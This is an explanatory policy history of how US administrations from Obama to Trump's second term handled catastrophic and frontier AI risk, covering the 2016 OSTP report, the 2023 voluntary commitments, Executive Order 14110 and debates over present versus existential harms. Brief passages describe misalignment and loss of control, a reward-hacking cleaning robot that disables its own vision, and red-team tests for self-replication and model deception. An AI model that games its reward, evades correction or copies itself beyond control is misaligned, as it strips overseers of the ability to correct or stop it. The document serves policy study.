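# How US Administrations Have Treated Frontier and Catastrophic AI Risk

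## What catastrophic AI risk means, and how little US policy said about it before 2023

Frontier AI policy deals with the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, called frontier models. In the United States, part of that policy concerns catastrophic risk, the possibility that such models could cause mass casualties or damage on a comparable scale. Existential risk is the part of catastrophic risk that threatens humanity's survival or its future. Presidents and their agencies have made most of this policy, largely without new legislation, and nearly all of it dates from 2023 or later. In July 2023, Joe Biden's White House obtained safety commitments from leading AI companies, and in October Biden signed an executive order on AI. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 promising American dominance in AI, and his administration has had to decide how much of the earlier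 policy to keep.

Federal officials had encountered the subject of catastrophic AI risk by 2016 at the latest, but in the documents they produced between then and 2021, they mostly set it aside or did not mention it.

### The three harms

Most official concern falls on three kinds of harm. One is the use of AI to make weapons that kill on a large scale, which US documents group as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Biological weapons receive the most attention. A would-be attacker needs knowledge, materials and laboratory skill, and the worry is that AI makes the knowledge easy to obtain. According to the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026), large language models now offer useful technical guidance throughout the work of engineering a pathogen, and specialised design tools can produce new proteins and predict what a genetic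 change will do to an organism. The concern crosses party lines. *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), opens with a statement from the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan that AI could give malicious actors new ways to make harmful pathogens.

A cyberattack on critical infrastructure targets the computer systems that run services such as electricity, water, hospitals and banking. A model that can find flaws in software and write code to exploit them lets an attacker work faster, and it may let a less skilled attacker attempt what once took a team. Defenders can use the same ability to find and repair the flaws first, so restricting it hinders them too. Infrastructure was vulnerable to cyberattack before these models existed. *Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, a chapter of the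 2021 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), traced that vulnerability to the dependence of every part of life on digital systems.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably oversee, correct or stop an AI system. It requires no human attacker. The cause researchers usually have in mind is misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that its developers did not intend. Misalignment becomes dangerous when the system can also act on its aims and evade correction. Loss of control is harder to test for than the other harms, because evaluators can measure how much a model helps a person plan an attack but have much less evidence about what it would do if nobody could stop it. Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) included all three harms in its legal definition of dangerous general-purpose models.

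### What a president can do without a new law

The president's main instrument is the executive order, which, as Ballotpedia's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* explains, requires executive branch officials to take or stop some action and cites the authority under which the president is acting. A national security memorandum similarly instructs defence, intelligence and other security agencies, and the president can classify all or part of it. Both bind officials, but to bind a company the president needs a statute that already gives the government some power over it, such as a power to demand information or control exports. Where no statute fits, the White House can ask companies for voluntary commitments, which depend on publicity and goodwill because no court will enforce them. The government can also refuse to buy from firms that do not meet its terms, though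 this influences only firms that want the business.

Presidents can use these tools quickly, but a successor can revoke an order or a memorandum with a signature. The closing section of Trump's first order on AI, the White House's *Executive Order 13859* (2019), illustrates other limits. Agencies must carry out the order within existing law and with whatever money Congress provides, and nobody gains a right to enforce it against the government. One instrument can also lead to another. Trump signed a companion security memorandum the same day, and he used the order to direct the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal regulation, to write guidance for every agency.

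### The 2016 report and its case for waiting

Barack Obama's administration took up advanced AI in its last year. In May 2016 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), the president's science staff, announced a series of workshops, one of which dealt with safety and control. A call for public comment drew 161 responses. The administration published its conclusions that October in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a report from the National Science and Technology Council, through which the White House coordinates science policy across agencies.

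The council distinguished narrow AI, which does particular jobs such as translation or image recognition, from general AI, a hypothetical future system at least as capable as a person across all cognitive tasks. It then described the fear that a sufficiently intelligent system might design a better one, which would design a better one still, until machines far surpassed people and escaped their understanding and control. In that scenario, people would at best lose command of their own future and at worst go extinct. The council noted that science fiction had long used this scenario and that some influential industry leaders had recently voiced the same fear. It also said that many researchers held a more hopeful view, in which intelligent systems would be safe assistants and teammates.

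The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy", partly because it agreed with what it took to be the consensus of private-sector experts, that general AI was at least decades away. In a covering letter, John Holdren, Obama's science adviser, and Megan Smith, the chief technology officer, wrote that machines with broad human-level intelligence were very unlikely within 20 years. The council also noted that past predictions about AI had been too optimistic. Herbert Simon, a pioneer of the field, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay people at chess within a decade, but it took four decades.

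But the council's central argument was that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not superintelligence will prove dangerous. It reasoned that work on the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems builds the capacity to deal with worse ones, and that research on longer-term capabilities can proceed alongside. It thought it prudent to pay some attention to harmful superintelligence, but not to make it the main driver of policy.

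The council considered the concern and rejected at least its urgency. Its argument is persuasive for the policies it had in mind, such as research on making AI systems reliable, which is worth funding under either assumption. The argument does not hold for measures that are burdensome now and help only if the danger is real, such as holding back a model until the government has tested it for weapons-related abilities. The council considered no such measure in making its case. It also tied extreme harm to superintelligence, but a model that is merely very good at biology or at breaking into computers would raise the concerns policymakers now have, and a forecast about general AI is a poor guide to when such a model will arrive.

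The forecast was less settled than the verdict implies. In a footnote, the council said expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away. It also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, but warned that such predictions were highly uncertain.

The council mostly recommended monitoring. It asked its AI subcommittee to report regularly to senior officials on progress, especially on milestones that might signal the approach of general AI. It also wanted the government to follow developments abroad, and it suggested that companies keep the government informed, including about milestones they expected to reach soon. This last suggestion was the weak point, because companies had no obligation to tell the government anything. The council noted that competition might also push commercial laboratories toward secrecy and make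 monitoring harder. The researchers whom officials consulted proposed several signs to look for: systems that handle broader and less structured tasks, a single method that replaces several, and progress on specific problems such as transfer learning, in which a model applies what it learned on one task to others. The council gave the example of a model that learns to translate English into Spanish and can then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or to write poetry in Russian. Large language models now do all of these things, so the signs were well chosen.

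The council said more about misalignment than its verdict on superintelligence would suggest. Its chapter on safety drew on "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, spoke at the June workshop and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot, which may switch off its own vision if its designers reward it for finding no mess. The robot also has to learn from very little feedback what people would want it to throw away if they can check its work only rarely. The council treated these as engineering problems. It recommended that AI specialists and safety professionals build a mature field of AI safety engineering, and it accepted the principle that nobody should deploy a system without justified confidence that it is safe and controllable.

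The council said less about security. It acknowledged that AI would serve cyber offence as well as defence, but it wrote almost entirely about defence: finding vulnerabilities, anticipating attacks, and protecting AI systems themselves. Its discussion of weapons dealt with autonomy, for which the Defense Department already had a review procedure. Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012, requires senior officials to review and approve a weapon that can select and engage targets with lethal force on its own, once before formal development and again before the military fields it. The council did not mention biological weapons in its chapter on security.

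The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, called the report very promising in *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) and singled out the recommendation to invest in research on longer-term capabilities. Hibbard (2016), in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, objected to the comparison of AI's promise with that of mobile computing, because he thought the evolution of the human brain was a closer parallel. He suspected that OSTP's staff knew this and did not want to alarm the public, but he offered no evidence, and the council's own description of human extinction does not seem intended to reassure.

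### The first Trump administration: silence, then a narrow scope

Trump's order of February 2019 is about American leadership in AI. It tells agencies to prioritise AI research, open federal data to researchers, train workers and reduce barriers to the use of AI. The danger it addresses is that strategic competitors might acquire American technology. It contains nothing like the council's argument, has no provisions on mass-casualty weapons or loss of control, and takes no position on whether AI could cause a catastrophe. The provisions closest to the harms described above are an objective that technical standards should minimise vulnerability to attacks from malicious actors, and an instruction to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's measurement and standards agency, to plan for standards that support reliable and robust systems.

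This omission is weak evidence of what officials believed. Trump also called for an action plan to protect the American advantage in AI, and its drafters could classify all or part of it, so the public text cannot show whether security officials discussed more serious harms in private.

The Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2020), which director Russell Vought sent to agency heads that November, covered only narrow AI and only applications outside government. It therefore excluded general AI, the source of the Obama council's long-term worry. Vought wrote that agencies "must avoid a precautionary approach" that holds AI to an impossibly high standard, and that they need not mitigate every foreseeable risk. He told them to weigh costs against benefits, compare an AI system with whatever it would replace, and consider leaving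 it unregulated.

That amounts to a rejection of precaution as a method, but Vought did not find that catastrophic harm is impossible or remote. He told agencies to match their response to the size of the possible consequences, which leaves room for severe harm. In practice, though, his method suits risks with a track record. An agency can count the accidents that a driver-assistance system prevents or causes, but it has no comparable data on an engineered epidemic. A benefit-cost test based on quantified harms will tend to give such an event little weight unless someone deliberately includes it.

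Two passages go beyond ordinary product safety. Vought asked agencies to be mindful of malicious uses of AI, including adversarial use against the businesses they regulate, and to consider national security implications where relevant. In a technical appendix, the Office of Management and Budget also described misalignment almost exactly as a safety researcher would. It warned that when people delegate decisions to AI, the system may pursue its defined goals in ways that diverge from what they originally intended, and it listed harms to privacy, civil rights, confidentiality, security and safety as consequences. For higher-risk applications, it suggested that agencies consider back-up systems, methods of controlling a system's capabilities, and ways to detect and correct failures. Federal guidance therefore described the mechanism behind loss of control by 2020, but only in connection with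 everyday harms and without suggesting that it could operate on a larger scale.

By May 2021, after Trump had left office, agencies were supposed to submit plans listing their powers over AI and any regulation they were considering. *M-21-06* (2021), the one-sentence response from the Department of Energy, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, reported "no information."

### The National Security Commission on AI

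Congress, meanwhile, created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the 2019 defence authorisation act. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was its chair, and Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, was vice chair. The commissioners approved their final report in March 2021. According to Defense One's *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds* (2021), their main message was that the United States risked losing its lead and that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies should become "AI-ready" by 2025. The commission's advice to the president and Congress was not binding.

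Researchers on catastrophic risk had tried to influence the outcome. In September 2020, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI answered the commission's call for evidence with *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies*.

The commissioners came closer than the first Trump administration's order or guidance to treating AI as a source of large-scale danger. They warned that AI was transforming existing threats, creating new ones and worsening the country's exposure to cyber intrusion. They also worried that a conflict could escalate faster than leaders can manage because machines on each side react to one another. NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* proposed reducing this risk through continued rigorous testing, talks with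 competitors, international standards of practice and limits on specific applications. The Cipher Brief quotes the commission's proposal that American leaders publicly affirm that only humans can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and seek the same commitment from Russia and China.

This was a mass-casualty risk, and the remedy was human control. It differs from what researchers on frontier models call loss of control, because it involves a weapon or command system that a military has chosen to build and field, and a government can decide to keep people in charge of it. Even so, the commissioners accepted only limited restraint. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, they ruled out the United States joining any binding ban on autonomous weapons. They argued that properly designed and tested systems can comply with the laws of war, and that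 a treaty would keep the United States and its allies from using them.

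## How the White House took up frontier AI risk in 2023

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the Biden administration's AI policy dealt mainly with discrimination and privacy. In *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, Biden (2023) traced that policy to the AI Bill of Rights, which the White House had introduced in October 2022, and to a February 2023 order on algorithms that discriminate. White House officials then met company heads and researchers, and fifteen companies made public promises about testing and security. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required leading developers to share the results of safety tests with the government.

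### How the subject reached the president

Biden said in *Remarks in a Meeting With Business and Academic Leaders on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that he had discussed AI's possibilities and risks with his outside council of science advisers, PCAST, early in 2023. Arati Prabhakar, who directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy and co-chaired the council, recalled a narrower discussion of how AI was transforming research, according to the minutes of PCAST's *Public Meeting of the President’s Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2024).

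On 4 May, Vice President Kamala Harris and nine senior officials met the heads of four frontier AI companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The officials included the national security adviser and the heads of domestic and economic policy, so the White House was involving more than its science staff in AI. Biden dropped by and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger". In its summary of the meeting, the White House (2023) listed risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but named no particular catastrophe. The group discussed the need for companies to be more open about their systems, for ways to evaluate whether a system is safe, and for protection of the systems against attackers. The promises that companies made in July covered all three.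 In *Statement by the Vice President After Meeting with CEOs*, Harris (2023) said that AI could "dramatically increase threats to safety and security". The companies then asked for a follow-up meeting on cybersecurity, which the White House hosted.

The White House also announced a public test of several companies' models at DEF CON 31, a hacker convention held in Las Vegas that August. CFO Dive named Anthropic, Google, Hugging Face, Microsoft and Nvidia among the participating companies. The exercise was a form of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail or do harm, and it gave the method official backing before the companies promised to use it. Members of the public can test whether a chatbot gives false or offensive answers, but a convention is a poor place to test for the gravest harms, such as helping someone make a pathogen, because those tests need specialists and some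 secrecy.

Two public statements put human extinction in the news that spring. In March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed it, less than four weeks after their White House meeting. There is little sign that either statement set the White House's agenda, though officials almost certainly knew of both. Biden did not mention extinction in his prepared remarks on AI in June or July, and the White House did not ask companies to pause.

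The guests Biden met at a San Francisco hotel on 20 June suggest that he took a broad view of AI risk. The official list, reproduced in Gangitano's *Pool Reports of June 20, 2023* (2023), included Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, the children's advocate Jim Steyer, Joy Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League, the AI researchers Fei-Fei Li and Oren Etzioni, and the Nobel Prize-winning chemist Jennifer Doudna. The Los Angeles Times' *In San Francisco, Biden says AI has ‘enormous promise’* (2023) described some of them as among the loudest critics of big technology companies. Biden said he had "a lot to learn", and his public remarks that day were about privacy, bias, disinformation and ensuring that systems are safe before release.

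Fortune (2023) reported on 20 June that the office of Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, was preparing a set of federal actions on AI, that top officials were meeting two or three times a week, and that the administration wanted commitments from companies. Zients's deputy, Bruce Reed, attended the May meeting and travelled with Biden to San Francisco. Prabhakar attended both the May and June meetings. The role of Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University scholar who served as White House special adviser on AI, is harder to determine. He is not on the participant list for either meeting, but attendance is a poor measure of what an adviser contributes in drafting.

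### What moved Biden

The fullest contemporary account of Biden's motives is an Associated Press report by Boak and O'Brien (2023), *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry*. Biden believed the government had been late to address the risks of social media, and he told Zients that on AI it could not "move at a normal government pace". Biden himself compared AI with social media in June and July. Reed told the reporters that Biden had seen fake images of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a voice from a three-second sample. According to Boak and O'Brien, Biden gave priority to labelling AI-generated content because of the possibility of false images and sounds, and he also wanted to protect older people from phone scams that use cloned voices.

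These motives are well attested, but they explain the policy's provisions on labelling better than those on weapons. Public accounts of the meetings do not make clear who first proposed testing models for biological, cyber and self-replication risks. The companies and security officials are both plausible sources. OpenAI had already let an outside group test whether GPT-4 could replicate itself before releasing the model in March. Both explanations could be true, and neither requires Biden to have had his own views on biological risks.

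In a better-known episode, Biden and Reed watched *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One*, whose villain is a rogue AI that sinks a submarine, at Camp David. Reed told the Associated Press that if Biden "hadn't already been concerned" before the film, he "saw plenty more to worry about" in it. Fortune (2023) went further and wrote that the villain "helped inspire" Biden to sign the order, though Reed's remark suggested that Biden was already worried. The timing also weakens Fortune's claim, because the film opened in July 2023 and Zients's office was already planning federal action and seeking promises from companies by June.

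### The eight commitments

On 21 July, Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed on 12 September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The text in White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) runs in this order:

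1. Red-teaming. Companies test new models themselves and bring in independent experts, and they publish their testing procedures.
2. Information sharing. They join a forum to develop shared safety standards, and they work toward telling other companies and governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
3. Security of model weights. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Companies limit staff access to unreleased weights, store them securely and run a programme to detect insider threats.
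4. Outside reporting. They offer bounties or prizes to people who find and report weaknesses, or extend existing schemes to AI.
5. Marking AI-generated content. They develop watermarks or other means of showing that AI produced a piece of audio or video.
6. Public reports. For each significant new release, they describe what the model can and cannot do, which uses suit it, and what safety tests found.
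7. Research on societal risks. They study bias and privacy, protect children and empower their trust and safety teams.
8. Public benefit. They support AI research on problems such as cancer, climate change and cyber threats, and help train students and workers.

The provisions on catastrophic risk are mostly in the first commitment, which lists subjects that deserve "significant attention" in red-teaming. Testers should examine whether a model makes biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to design, obtain or use. The list does not mention nuclear weapons. Testers should also examine whether a model helps find and exploit software flaws, although the commitment adds that this ability has defensive uses and might properly stay in a product. Two further items are closely related to loss of control: a model's capacity to copy itself, or "self-replicate", and the effect of giving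 it tools, including control of physical systems. Self-replication matters because people may find it hard to shut down a system that can move to other computers. The second and third commitments support these tests by sharing information about dangerous capabilities and protecting dangerous models from theft.

The companies did not promise any particular response if they found a dangerous capability, and the commitments set no level of danger at which they must delay a model or keep it off the market. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, noted that the announcement did not address open-sourcing (publishing a model for anyone to download) or principles for release decisions. Open-sourcing matters because a developer cannot recall a model once other people have copies.

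The scope was also narrow. The July promises about particular models applied only to those "overall more powerful" than any then on the market, such as GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. CNAS (2023), a security think tank in Washington, pointed out that this excluded any model only as capable as GPT-4, and apparently specialised systems too. Those would include biological design tools.

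The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed July's wording for the companies that signed in September, so that the promises applied to models more powerful than the signing company's own best. July's version applied only to models more powerful than any in the industry, so a firm such as Cohere might never have had to test one. The September version also added that companies need consider the listed risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". That is reasonable for an image generator, but it also lets a company decide for itself whether its model poses a biological risk, which the test is partly meant to find out.

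### Why promises came before the order

Officials presented the promises as a stopgap. In July, the White House called them "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same subjects took effect. Biden said the same day that managing the risk would require new laws, regulations and oversight. In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described them as a "bridge to government action".

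The obvious advantage of voluntary commitments was speed. Companies could start at once, whereas agencies would need between 90 and 365 days to carry out the tasks in the executive order. Congress was slower still. Michigan Public's *These tech giants are at the White House today* (2023) reported that senators were only about to hold a closed-door forum with developers the day after the September announcement. Most leading developers were also American, so seven signatures covered much of the frontier. And companies could promise things that a president had no clear power to demand, such as hiring outside testers or restricting employees' access to model weights. When Biden did impose a reporting duty, he had to rely on an existing statute, the Defense Production Act.

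The White House also consulted twenty governments on the commitments and presented them as a complement to the G7's work and to Britain's AI safety summit, which opened two days after Biden signed the executive order.

Officials worked on the voluntary promises and the executive order at the same time, and finished the promises, the easier of the two, first. According to AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, an entry in a database of AI policy documents, the administration announced in July that it was already developing an executive order, so officials did not turn to compulsion only after finding promises inadequate. The reasons given here come from officials' public statements or are inferred from the circumstances, and an account of the private deliberations might add others.

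Boak and O'Brien reported that labour and civil rights groups, worried about harms AI was already causing, pressed the White House throughout. Biden reviewed the final order in the Oval Office on 26 October, in a meeting that was scheduled for 30 minutes and lasted 70.

### Whether the companies kept their promises

The White House set up no way to check whether companies kept their commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to check this from outside in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the commitments, and applied them to all 16 signatories. For red-teaming, for example, the three indicators were whether a company tests internally, whether it uses outside testers, and whether the testing covers every listed risk. The researchers used only what each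 company had itself published by the end of 2024. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 indicators (83 percent), followed by Anthropic with 80 percent and Google with 77 percent. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13 percent. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 percent and the September group 45 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, took the top six places.

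| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reports | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Public benefit | 35% |
| Outside reporting | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The companies scored highest on marking content, but that score is inflated because half of them made no audio or visual models and so met the commitment without doing anything. The eight that did make such models still averaged 84 percent. The companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, whether one uses the 17 percent in Wang and colleagues' summary or the 23 percent in their results. The two figures differ because Palantir has full marks in the detailed scores but is listed in the text among the companies with none.

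A few individual indicators are more informative about catastrophic risk than the average. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered all the listed subjects. They were also the only companies credited with sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Five of the 16 companies published safety evaluations. Every indicator counts equally, and marking content has four indicators while red-teaming has three, so a company could earn a respectable total while showing little on the promises most directly related to mass harm.

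The study's main limit is that undisclosed compliance scores zero. A company that guarded its weights well but didn't say so would score the same as one that left them exposed, and silence about security is sometimes prudent. Amazon, a possible example, received credit for internal red-teaming but not for covering all the listed risks. In a statement later published by the Brennan Center (2025), a law and policy institute, Amazon said it had tested its Nova models across a range of threats and had worked with other companies on testing methods for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and for deception by models. The scorers may have missed this work, or it may have fallen short of their standard, but Amazon's description is too general to tell which.

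Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and note that, apart from the commitment on public reports, companies had not promised to publish evidence of compliance. This is slightly too generous on red-teaming, because the first commitment also includes a promise to disclose testing procedures. A company that disclosed nothing about its red-teaming therefore came closer to breaking a promise than one that disclosed nothing about the security of its model weights.

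The companies' own claims are not a reliable substitute. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models' capabilities and limitations, but Wang and colleagues did not count public information toward that commitment. Salesforce pointed to its bounty scheme without saying whether the scheme covered its AI systems.

Even a perfect score would not show that the promises changed anything. Companies had commercial reasons to describe what their models could do, and all 16 did so. The early signatories may have scored higher because firms already inclined to test their models were the first to sign, the explanation Wang and colleagues favour. The evidence suggests that the promises gave outsiders a standard to hold companies to, and that the companies with the most capable models could usually show more evidence of meeting it than the rest. It does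 not establish that any company held back a dangerous model or tested one it would otherwise have ignored. Trump's revocation of Biden's order in January 2025 did not cancel the promises, and when his administration sought an accord with AI companies in September 2026, it also made the terms voluntary.

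## Existential risk versus present harms inside the Biden administration

In 2023, labour and civil rights groups pressed the White House to deal with the discrimination, surveillance, fraud and damage to workers' pay and conditions that AI was already causing. Security specialists wanted it to prepare for models that could help people make weapons or could escape human control. A long executive order could cover both concerns, but agencies employed few AI specialists and the president had few powers to bind companies, so it mattered which harms officials took up first.

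### The two positions

Alondra Nelson was the official most closely associated with concern about present harms. A sociologist, she led OSTP, the White House science office, for most of 2022. Under her, the office produced the 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the computer scientists Sorelle Friedler and Suresh Venkatasubramanian helped write. Its non-binding principles cover automated systems, however simple, that affect people's rights, opportunities or access to services. Nelson left the government in early 2023, before the heads of frontier companies came to the White House.

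The best argument for starting with present harms is that the evidence is better. When software wrongly ends someone's benefits, investigators can find the person, trace the error and check whether a correction worked. Agencies also learn to audit AI by doing it, and an agency that cannot fix a faulty benefits algorithm is poorly prepared for more capable systems. Critics of the AI companies added that talk of future catastrophe can suit these companies, because it draws attention away from the products they already sell and makes officials depend on their expertise.

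Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott were among those on the other side. Matheny held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), and then became head of RAND, a research organisation with a long history of defence work. Alstott directed RAND's Center for Technology and Security Policy. The best argument for their priorities is that the government needs working tests before a dangerous model exists, because nobody can recall an engineered pathogen, whereas an agency can restore benefits it wrongly stopped. Existing law also left a larger gap here, since civil rights and consumer law already covered much discrimination and fraud, with or without AI, but no federal law required a developer to check whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. The weakness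 of this position in 2023 was that no such attack had happened, and estimates of how soon a model could assist one depended heavily on judgement.

The officials who ran the 2023 process do not clearly belong to either side. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, had described Biden as worried about both cloned voices and rogue AI. The White House's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) assigned both kinds of work to OSTP, which Arati Prabhakar led by then. OSTP had to write a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and help OMB, the White House budget office, write rules for government AI that affects people's rights.

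### Harris in London

On 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, Vice President Kamala Harris spoke at the US embassy in London, the day before she was due at Britain's AI Safety Summit. Her speech, *Remarks by Vice President Harris on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Harris, 2023), began with the threat of cyberattacks on an unprecedented scale and AI-designed biological weapons that could endanger millions. She said people often call these the existential threats of AI because they could endanger humanity's existence. This was a loose use of "existential", since humanity would survive a weapon that killed millions. She did not mention loss of control over AI, which had been prominent in that spring's warnings about extinction.

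Harris then gave four examples of threats that "to many people, also feel existential": an older man loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, an abusive partner threatens a woman with explicit deepfakes, a young father goes to prison because of biased facial recognition, and people cannot tell fact from fiction because of a flood of AI-made falsehoods. She asked of the first, "is that not existential for him?", and asked the same about the woman, the father's family and democracy.

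People who speak of existential risk usually mean a risk to humanity, and they generally think it deserves priority even when it is unlikely. Harris used "existential" to describe how badly a harm affects the person who suffers it. A man who loses his medical care may be as badly off as a victim of a pandemic, so her usage does not rank one kind of risk above another. She concluded that AI safety must cover the "full spectrum" of risk, from threats to humanity as a whole to threats to individuals, communities and institutions.

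This is persuasive as a claim about what a government owes its citizens. Someone in prison because of a software error has no reason to accept that his case must wait for work on pandemics. It is less useful for deciding how to spend a limited budget, because Harris did not compare how likely the harms were, how many people each would affect or whether they were reversible. She called the weapons and cyber threats profound and described the others as additional, so she was not dismissing catastrophic risk. The Independent's *Vice president Harris sets out measures to tackle ‘full spectrum’ of AI* reported that she said safety had to go beyond "existential" fears, which is accurate if "beyond" means "in addition to".

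Harris's definition had no legal force, and Biden's order does not define AI safety, but opponents used her definition against the order. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), wrote to Matheny about RAND's part in the order. He quoted Harris's definition as the meaning of "AI risks" in section 4, the part on safety and security, and called that section a plan to control speech. That is not an accurate description of the tests whose results developers initially had to report, which covered biological weapons, software flaws, the use of tools and self-replication. Cruz had somewhat better grounds for worry about later tests, because NIST, the government's standards agency, was to write guidance for them, and the order's definition of red-teaming includes looking for discriminatory outputs. Harris's broad definition appealed to people worried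 about either kind of harm, but it also let critics attack weapons testing as part of a campaign against misinformation.

### Fellows, funders and RAND

In October 2023, Politico reported that a network of donors was pushing Washington to focus on the long-term risks of AI. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report for Fortune, wrote that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

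The Horizon Institute for Public Service ran the fellowship at the centre of the report. It started with $2.9 million from Open Philanthropy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) described Horizon's purpose more neutrally as training people with technical expertise and helping them find one- or two-year policy placements.

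The funding and placements are documented, but the claim that the fellows turned policy away from present harms was inferred from their funder's priorities and the offices where they worked. The suspicion is reasonable, because a donor who helps choose which experts reach Washington can influence the advice officials hear without instructing anyone. Proving it would require an example of a fellow changing a particular policy, and fellows in congressional offices were not drafting a presidential order. Lazzaro called the influence covert, which is only partly fair because Open Philanthropy published grants on its website, though the public cannot learn from a grant notice who pays a particular aide.

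The evidence about RAND is stronger. In December 2023, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts and had been especially involved in section 4. According to Cruz's letter, which relies on Bordelon's reporting, Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help days before Biden signed the order. A RAND spokesperson replied that the organisation had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. In both accounts RAND contributed to the drafting, but they differ on how much it wrote.

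Cruz also argued that the order included all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September 2023. The match suggests that he influenced the order, but he testified less than six weeks before the signing and may have been describing ideas already under discussion. The main subjects of the reporting duty also predated his testimony, since companies had agreed in July to test for biological risks, software flaws and self-replication.

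Open Philanthropy made two gifts to RAND for Matheny to spend at his discretion. He used the first, of $5.5 million, for a technology policy training programme and a research fund. In its notice of that gift, Open Philanthropy praised his earlier work and openly placed the money within its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* dates the second gift, of $10.5 million, to October 2023, which was probably too late for it to have paid for much of the drafting. Cruz was wrong to call Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, but there were financial and personal ties. Moskovitz was a major investor in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, and Matheny was one of five members of the trust that helps oversee Anthropic.

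Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser on AI, also had a connection to Open Philanthropy. Documents obtained by the Washington Examiner show that Matheny hired him from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which Matheny had founded and which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, and the federal government reimbursed it every month under a law that lets agencies borrow specialists. Buchanan said he had strictly followed the law and ethical standards, and that he answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts. The newspaper cautioned that the connection does not mean donors dictated his views. Because taxpayers covered his salary, the documents are better evidence of a close professional network than of a donor paying for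 White House work.

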